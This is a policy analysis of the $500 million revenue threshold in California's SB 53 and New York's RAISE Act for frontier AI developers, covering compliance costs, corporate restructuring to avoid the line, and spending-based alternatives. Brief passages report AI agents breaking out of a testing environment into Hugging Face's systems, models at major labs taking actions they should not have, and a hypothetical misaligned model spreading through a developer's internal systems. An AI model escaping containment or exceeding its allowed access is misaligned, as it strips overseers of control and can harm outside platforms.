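Even $1.4 million is less than 0.3% of $500 million in revenue. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities could cost much more than writing about it, but neither act prescribes specific tests. A large developer has to do the testing that its own framework promises, so a company could keep this cost low by promising little testing.

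A company that stayed below the $500 million threshold would also avoid New York's yearly fee for DIGIT's costs. In the earlier hypothetical, where six companies split $5 million equally, each paid about $833,000.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold. The fine matters only to a company that expects to break the law, perhaps by accident. In a letter reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), business groups called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct violations, but the final act does not give them that time.

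A company that committed five violations in each state could owe $5 million in fines in California and $13 million in New York, where the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation. If there were a 5% chance of this in a given year, the expected cost would be $900,000. Adding the highest paperwork estimate and the fee brings the total to about $3.1 million in the first year, or 0.6% of revenue.

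Avoiding the heavier duties could be worth much more than $3 million to a company that wants to disclose less about safety or do less of it. A developer below the $500 million revenue line can keep its safety procedures private and abandon a voluntary policy without explaining why. Anthropic warned the committee that, without SB 53, competition could give laboratories growing reasons to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

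The savings could also grow if lawmakers add duties. Governor Hochul has said that New York could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reports. If the state imposed that requirement only on large developers, staying below $500 million would save a company more. California's recent recommendations include baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, so a company could not avoid those standards by staying below the threshold.

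### What a company would still have to do

A smaller frontier developer still has the basic duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, although the main penalty sections do not cover smaller developers. If it sells its models in Europe, it also has to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which has no revenue threshold.

The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so every frontier model under SB 53 exceeds it. The company that supplies such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue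 or €15 million, whichever is higher. A laboratory with $480 million in revenue could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million in Europe, many times California's maximum for a single violation.

Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet the underlying duties either way. Gounardes and Bores (2025), who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers chose to follow the code. They took this as proof that companies could follow similar rules in New York.

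A signatory that escaped the heavier American duties would therefore still have to write a safety framework, and would mainly avoid having to publish it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) draws the same contrast for information about models, which goes to regulators under the EU act and to the public under SB 53. A laboratory that did no business in Europe would benefit more, because it would not have to write a framework either.

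Many leading developers had also published frameworks before any law required them. Both legislatures acknowledged this, California's in the findings reproduced by AGORA and New York's in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Anthropic told the California committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. For these companies, the extra cost of the law is the cost of making a voluntary policy binding, which is probably less than the cost of starting from nothing.

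### What a separation would cost

The software company described earlier would have to give up control of its AI unit to take it out of the group. It could then no longer order the unit to build models for the company's products or stop the unit from working with a competitor. If the company expects AI to become central to its business, this loss of control is probably the biggest drawback of restructuring, though it is hard to quantify.

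Tax is easier to estimate. Suppose the AI unit is worth $2 billion and the company's cost for tax purposes is $500 million. If the separation is taxable, the company owes 21% federal tax on a gain of $1.5 billion, or $315 million. If avoiding the laws' duties saves $3.1 million a year, the company would need about a century to recover the tax.

Section 355 of the federal tax code lets a company give a subsidiary to its shareholders without this tax. Among other conditions, the parent must hand over shares with at least 80% of the subsidiary's votes, and both businesses must generally have been active for five years. A young AI unit may not meet the five-year condition unless it counts as an expansion of an older business.

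The unit would also need its own contracts. Suppose it uses $400 million of computing power a year under an agreement its parent negotiated. Losing a 5% discount when it leaves would cost it $20 million a year, more than six times the savings. Suppliers of training data often forbid customers to transfer a licence without permission, and they can charge for that permission.

An independent laboratory would usually need its investors' consent to sell its model business, because investors in private companies commonly negotiate a veto over the sale of the main assets. They are unlikely to approve selling the most valuable one to save a few million dollars.

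### How companies have behaved near other size thresholds

Companies avoid legal thresholds when it is cheap to do so. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French companies from 1995 to 2007. These companies took on extra duties at 50 employees, including setting up a works council, which represents staff to management. More than 400 companies had 49 employees, but only about 160 had 50. The economists estimated that the rules cost companies the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

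Some of those companies may have been larger than they reported. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), at France's statistics office, found that the drop at 50 employees was much clearer in companies' tax filings than in payroll records. Developers also calculate their own revenue under the AI laws, and miscounting it is cheaper than restructuring.

Some American companies responded similarly to an audit rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have their financial controls assessed, but regulators repeatedly delayed the requirement for companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared exempt companies with similar ones that had to comply. It found that some exempt companies invested less, paid more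 cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, all of which can hold down the float.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below the $75 million public float threshold and found that compliance nearly doubled audit fees. Because companies could manipulate their float once they knew about the rule, he used their float from 2002, before the threshold mattered, to predict which would have to comply.

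*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) also found companies clustering below several float thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. From the size of the clusters, it estimated that the rules cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value.

In 2001 the United States raised the value at which companies had to notify the government of a merger from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among them. Companies therefore responded to the exemption by making more of these mergers, but this does not show that they altered deals to stay below the threshold.

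In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the merger notification threshold. Those deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more room to assign the deal a low value.

### Why AI developers have less reason to do this

A French company could stay below its threshold by not hiring one more person. It might also stay near 49 employees for years, so the saving recurred. AI developers tend to pass $500 million much faster. If annual revenue grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the number of years it takes to go from $450 million to $550 million is

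ln(550 / 450) / ln(*g*).

A company growing at 5% a year takes about four years to increase its revenue by about 20%, while one that triples its revenue each year takes about two months. Anthropic has grown even faster: its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue in all of 2025.

Holding back growth would also become more expensive each year. Suppose a laboratory would earn $200 million in 2026, $600 million in 2027 and $1.8 billion in 2028. To stay at $500 million, it would have to turn away $100 million in sales in 2027 and $1.3 billion in 2028. If half of those lost sales would have been profit, it would give up $50 million in profit in 2027 to save about $3 million.

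### Who might be tempted?

A laboratory with slow growth and revenue near $500 million has the most to gain from a small adjustment. If it expected $505 million in 2027, it could offer customers a 10% discount to start $6 million of work in January instead of December. This would cost $600,000 and keep it below the threshold for another year. The delay would be harder to repeat, because the postponed sales would count towards the next year's total.

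A reseller contract could have a longer effect. In the earlier example of sales through a cloud platform, a developer that lets the platform become the real seller cuts its own revenue from $600 million to $480 million. It still receives the same amount, but it has to give up some control over prices and customers. A developer could agree to this for ordinary commercial reasons and fall back below $500 million as a side effect.

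The other candidate is a laboratory with low sales that needs money. Suppose it has $50 million in annual revenue, and a technology company with $100 billion in revenue offers to invest $2 billion. If the investor takes 60% of the votes, the laboratory becomes a large developer. If the investor takes 30% and no other power over the business, the laboratory probably does not. Choosing the smaller stake costs nothing if both sides are happy with either.

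Even here, the AI laws would rarely determine the choice. A saving of $3.1 million is less than 0.2% of the investment. Founders usually care more about keeping control, and large buyers worry about merger review. A controlling buyer that already had a framework could also help the laboratory write one cheaply. The laws are more likely to change the decision of a laboratory that wants to keep its internal use of models out of the summaries that large developers send to the states.

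### What would an investigator see?

Neither the California committee's analysis nor EconoTimes' account of New York's registration launch gives a confirmed example of an AI company restructuring because of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because the committee wrote its analysis before SB 53 became law and the EconoTimes account is a short news item.

Economists could not look for avoidance as they did in France, because their method needs hundreds of companies on each side of a threshold, and only about a dozen developers are known to be plausible candidates for either tier. An investigator would have to examine individual deals instead.

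One clue would be revenue that stops just short of $500 million in December and jumps in January, which suggests that the company delayed sales, particularly if it gave customers discounts for waiting. A change of seller in a cloud contract late in the year would be similarly suspicious if prices, staff and customer service stayed the same.

In a spinout, the investigator would look for terms that let the old parent take the business back, such as an option to buy the shares at a fixed price. Continued funding from the parent would be weaker evidence, since many genuine spinouts need it. Board papers and emails would be the best evidence of motive. If they showed that directors had discussed the $500 million test but had mainly wanted to raise money or avoid a merger challenge, the case that the company restructured to avoid the test would be weak.

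New York's ownership filings would help only with a developer that had already registered. If a company later disappeared from the public list while the same models stayed on sale, DIGIT would have reason to ask why. A company that restructured before the first deadline, on 1 January 2027, might never appear on the list.

Proof that a company restructured to avoid the acts would not by itself establish a violation, because neither act has an anti-avoidance rule. An attorney general would have to use the documents to show that the old parent still had control, or that the company had counted its revenue wrongly. Companies may think otherwise, since Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* describes a power to pierce the corporate veil in cases of bad-faith structuring, but the amended RAISE Act contains no such power.

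## Does the revenue line miss developers it should cover, and what could replace it?

The $500 million test can miss a lab that trains powerful models with investors' money and sells little. Nobody has publicly identified such a company, so the criticism mostly concerns future developers. The main alternative is to count what a developer spends on AI, either instead of its revenue or in addition to it. That would cover well-funded labs with few customers, but it would still miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.

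### The case against revenue

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer earns $5 million or $5 billion a year. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made this argument in their SB 53 letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. The three groups cited DeepSeek as a small company whose models rivalled those of large developers.

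The letter also quotes the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's working group published in June 2025. The group called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape", saying they could overlook small companies with influential models and cover huge companies from other industries that were only exploring AI. SB 53 can still overlook small developers, but it mostly avoids covering those huge companies, because a retailer that only experiments with AI has not trained a frontier model.

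The group's warning was specifically about customary measures that don't reflect how the AI industry works. That describes a company's total revenue, but not its spending on AI research. The report is therefore a stronger argument against the current revenue test than against tests of developer size in general.

The revenue test can also miss a laboratory that has spent billions of dollars on training but has no product to sell yet. In October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that would widen the definition of who is covered. StateScoop describes the change as a way to reach well-funded companies that have nothing on the market yet.

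A developer can also create risk by using a model internally, which brings in no revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a developer that uses a misaligned model to build new models or monitor its own security. The misalignment could spread through the company's systems before any customer had access to them. Neither state currently requires developers below the revenue line to submit summaries of this kind of risk.

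StateScoop reports that in July 2026 a group of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode told StateScoop that every major frontier company had had incidents in which models took actions they should not have. The revenue test already covers the major companies, so these incidents are evidence that internal systems can do harm, but not that the test misses a dangerous developer.

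### The case for revenue

Senator Wiener, the committee's staff and Anthropic defended the test as a way to spare smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, has made the same argument for a federal bill that sets duties by developer size. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," he said, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

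Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that governments have few people who understand frontier AI, and that a high size threshold directs their attention to the developers that most need it. This is a reason to have a size test, but not a reason to measure size by revenue.

The computing threshold may already exempt most of the small developers that the revenue test is meant to protect. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a rule aimed at the most compute-intensive models would automatically exempt smaller developers. The revenue test would then add an exemption only for the unusual startup whose models exceed the computing threshold.

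Revenue is at least a familiar measure that California's privacy and climate laws already use, and auditors check the total for listed companies. Lawmakers also gave every frontier developer some basic duties, which reduces the harm if the line is in the wrong place, but the main penalty sections do not cover smaller developers.

Both sides are arguing about companies that may not exist yet. If the middle tier is empty, the revenue test neither exempts a dangerous developer from any requirements nor saves a startup any work. California's legislature expected that this might change, and found that smaller companies' models could pose risks in the future.

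According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal promptly after determining that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The final act keeps the finding about these developers but replaces this duty with a yearly review of the definitions.

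### How the alternatives compare

The California Department of Technology carries out that review. Section 22757.14, in AGORA's copy of the act, directs the department to favour tests that let a developer know its status before it trains or deploys a model, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. The table compares revenue and five alternatives on these three criteria.

| Test | Can a developer know its status before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
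|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Yes, except in early January or after a change of ownership | Fairly, apart from disputes over resellers and affiliates | Usually for listed companies, rarely for private ones |
| Spending on AI research and development | Yes, if the test uses the previous year | No, because someone must separate AI research from other costs | Rarely |
| Spending on computing power | Yes, if the test uses the previous year | Fairly, but less so for companies that own their chips | Partly, from chip purchases and cloud contracts |
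| Training compute alone | Usually, because developers plan large runs | Fairly, but it is getting harder | Roughly, from estimates |
| Tests of a model's capabilities | No | No | Only with access to the model |
| Designation by name | Only once an agency has decided | Yes for the developer, no for the agency | Yes, from a published list |

Revenue does at least as well on these three criteria as any alternative. But the criteria don't measure whether a test identifies the right developers, so a law that covered every AI company with an office in San Francisco would also do very well on them.

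The act directs the department to keep the definition aimed at well-resourced developers. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank is well-resourced in any ordinary sense, even if it has never made a sale. The department therefore has a good reason to recommend adding a spending test, even though that test scores lower for simplicity and verification.

A spending test raises accounting problems much like those of a revenue test. Suppose a laboratory buys $1.5 billion of chips in one year and expects to use them for five. Its accounts would normally spread the cost at about $300 million a year. A $1 billion test would cover the laboratory if it counted the cash paid that year, but might not if it counted only that year's share of the cost. A large technology company would also have to decide how much of an engineer's salary counts as AI research if the engineer works on both a model and a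 search engine.

**Training compute** is the measure experts disagree about most. CSET describes it as relatively easy to define, measure and verify. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that it suited regulators when progress came mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Governments could then track who was buying chips and energy and roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

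Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute thresholds are becoming less reliable. Developers once used about 1% of a model's training compute after pretraining, but industry observers put the share at 10% to 20% by mid-2025. Models also perform better when they get more computing power to work on a question, and a training threshold does not count that power. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list measurement problems, such as whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted from a checkpoint. Two states with the same 10^26 threshold could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether a model is covered.

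These criticisms apply to the present laws too, because both apply the revenue test only to developers that meet a training compute threshold. Changing the revenue test would not extend either law to a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring the danger, and the department may recommend them. But developers often cannot tell what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous capability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one.

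**Designation by name** would let an agency consider all of this evidence together. The California report points to the European Union's AI Act as a flexible example. Besides the 10^25 threshold, the regulator can consider a model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

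This flexibility brings delay and litigation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress allowed a council of federal regulators to name individual financial companies for stricter supervision. The insurer MetLife challenged its designation, and a federal court overturned it in 2016. An AI agency would also need a way to learn about laboratories that publish little, which is hard because neither state requires smaller developers to register.

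### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for a spending test. They argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. Regulators approve drugs individually because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because safety depends on how a developer monitors its systems, vets its staff and protects its research secrets.

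Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. Lawmakers could change it, count only spending on computing power, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

SB 53 already resembles that last option, with revenue in place of spending, but its framework requirement applies only to a developer's frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A large frontier developer could leave such a model out of its framework. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered company's duties could extend to all its models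 and systems.

The authors consider the objection that a company could split its research spending among several subsidiaries, each below $1 billion. They answer that courts and regulators have tools to deal with this, including veil-piercing and the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This is too optimistic about veil-piercing, which mainly determines who pays a company's debts. A rule that explicitly adds affiliates' spending together would be safer. The sample law has no such rule, although the authors say elsewhere that a law should treat related entities acting in concert as a group.

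A spending test does handle the spinouts described earlier better than a revenue test. When the $10 billion software company gives its AI unit to dispersed shareholders, the parent's revenue no longer counts toward the unit's total, and the unit drops below $500 million. But the unit keeps its research, so if it spends $1.2 billion a year on AI, it remains above a $1 billion spending line whoever owns it. Whether a rich investor buys 30% or 60% of a laboratory would also matter less, because the laboratory's own spending would count in either case.

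The authors accept that their test would miss some dangerous developers. If models well behind the frontier became able to help make biological weapons, a law limited to the biggest spenders would not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer to this beyond investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure. A spending test therefore does not resolve the business groups' objection about capable models from small companies such as DeepSeek.

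### One laboratory under three tests

The RAISE Act 2.0 would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion developing them over three years. A company that spends the same amount every year would pass that line at about $334 million a year, a third of the threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law.

Suppose an independent laboratory starts work in 2026, trains its first frontier model in 2027, and earns $50 million a year from a few research contracts. For the table, suppose also that the RAISE Act 2.0 is in force throughout and counts the most recent three years, and that all the laboratory's spending is on frontier models and is spread evenly through each year.

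| Year | Spending in the year | Total since 2026 | Present revenue test | RAISE Act 2.0 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $200 million | $200 million | Not large | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2027 | $500 million | $700 million | Not large | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2028 | $900 million | $1.6 billion | Not large | Covered from about the end of April | Not covered |
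| 2029 | $1.3 billion | $2.9 billion | Not large | Covered | Covered from 1 January |

Under the present test the laboratory never counts as large, although it spends $2.9 billion in four years. The New York bill would cover it once it had spent another $300 million in 2028. The sample law would cover it eight months later, because it plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2029. Outsiders would find that plan hard to check, since a private company's budget is secret and its managers can revise it.

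The New York bill would cover Safe Superintelligence, for example, if the company had trained a frontier model and spent just over a third of its roughly $3 billion on frontier models within three years.

Replacing the revenue test with a spending test could also exempt some companies that are now covered. For example, a bank with $2 billion in revenue that trained a single frontier model for $300 million counts as large today but would fall below both spending thresholds. Anthropic proposes covering a developer that passes either a revenue or a spending threshold, which would avoid some of these gaps. The bank would still be left out, because Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. Adding a spending test to the present company-wide revenue test would cover both the bank and the low-revenue laboratory.

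### Where a change could come from

The California Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. The department must consider views from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The legislature can ignore the recommendations, and a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028. The $500 million test will therefore probably determine which developers count as large in California until at least then.

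In New York, Gounardes has proposed two changes that would affect the revenue line differently. One, New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), introduced in May, would require minimum standards for large frontier developers' frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. The bill keeps the existing category of developer, so a company below $500 million in revenue would avoid a safety standard as well as paperwork. Mistakes in drawing the line would therefore matter more.

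The RAISE Act 2.0 would change the revenue line and impose heavier duties on the developers it covers. They would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. DIGIT could limit the computing power they use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

StateScoop's account of the bill does not mention affiliates. If only a laboratory's own spending counted, a parent company could buy the chips and keep the laboratory below $1 billion. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act defines an affiliate, and lawmakers could apply that definition to spending.

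AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits to duties similar to California's, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The Chip Dispatch article does not give Illinois's coverage test or its treatment of affiliates. The audits make that test more important, because a developer outside it would avoid an independent check on its safety practices.

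Three federal proposals could eventually matter more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a shared structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how they decide who owes what:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would set duties according to a developer's size, in the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Franklin introduced in July 2026. Ripon Advance's summary does not specify how the bill measures size or whether affiliates count. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version.
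- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A duty that begins at release would apply to a laboratory with no revenue, but would not by itself cover a model that the laboratory only used internally.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues group it with the MONITOR Act as the strongest federal legislation so far, but their comparison concerns the regulator's powers more than the choice of threshold or the treatment of affiliates.

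None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the revenue test could remain in force alongside a federal test. But § 22757.14 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the act's purposes. If Congress adopted a spending test, the department would have to consider recommending the same test to California's legislature.
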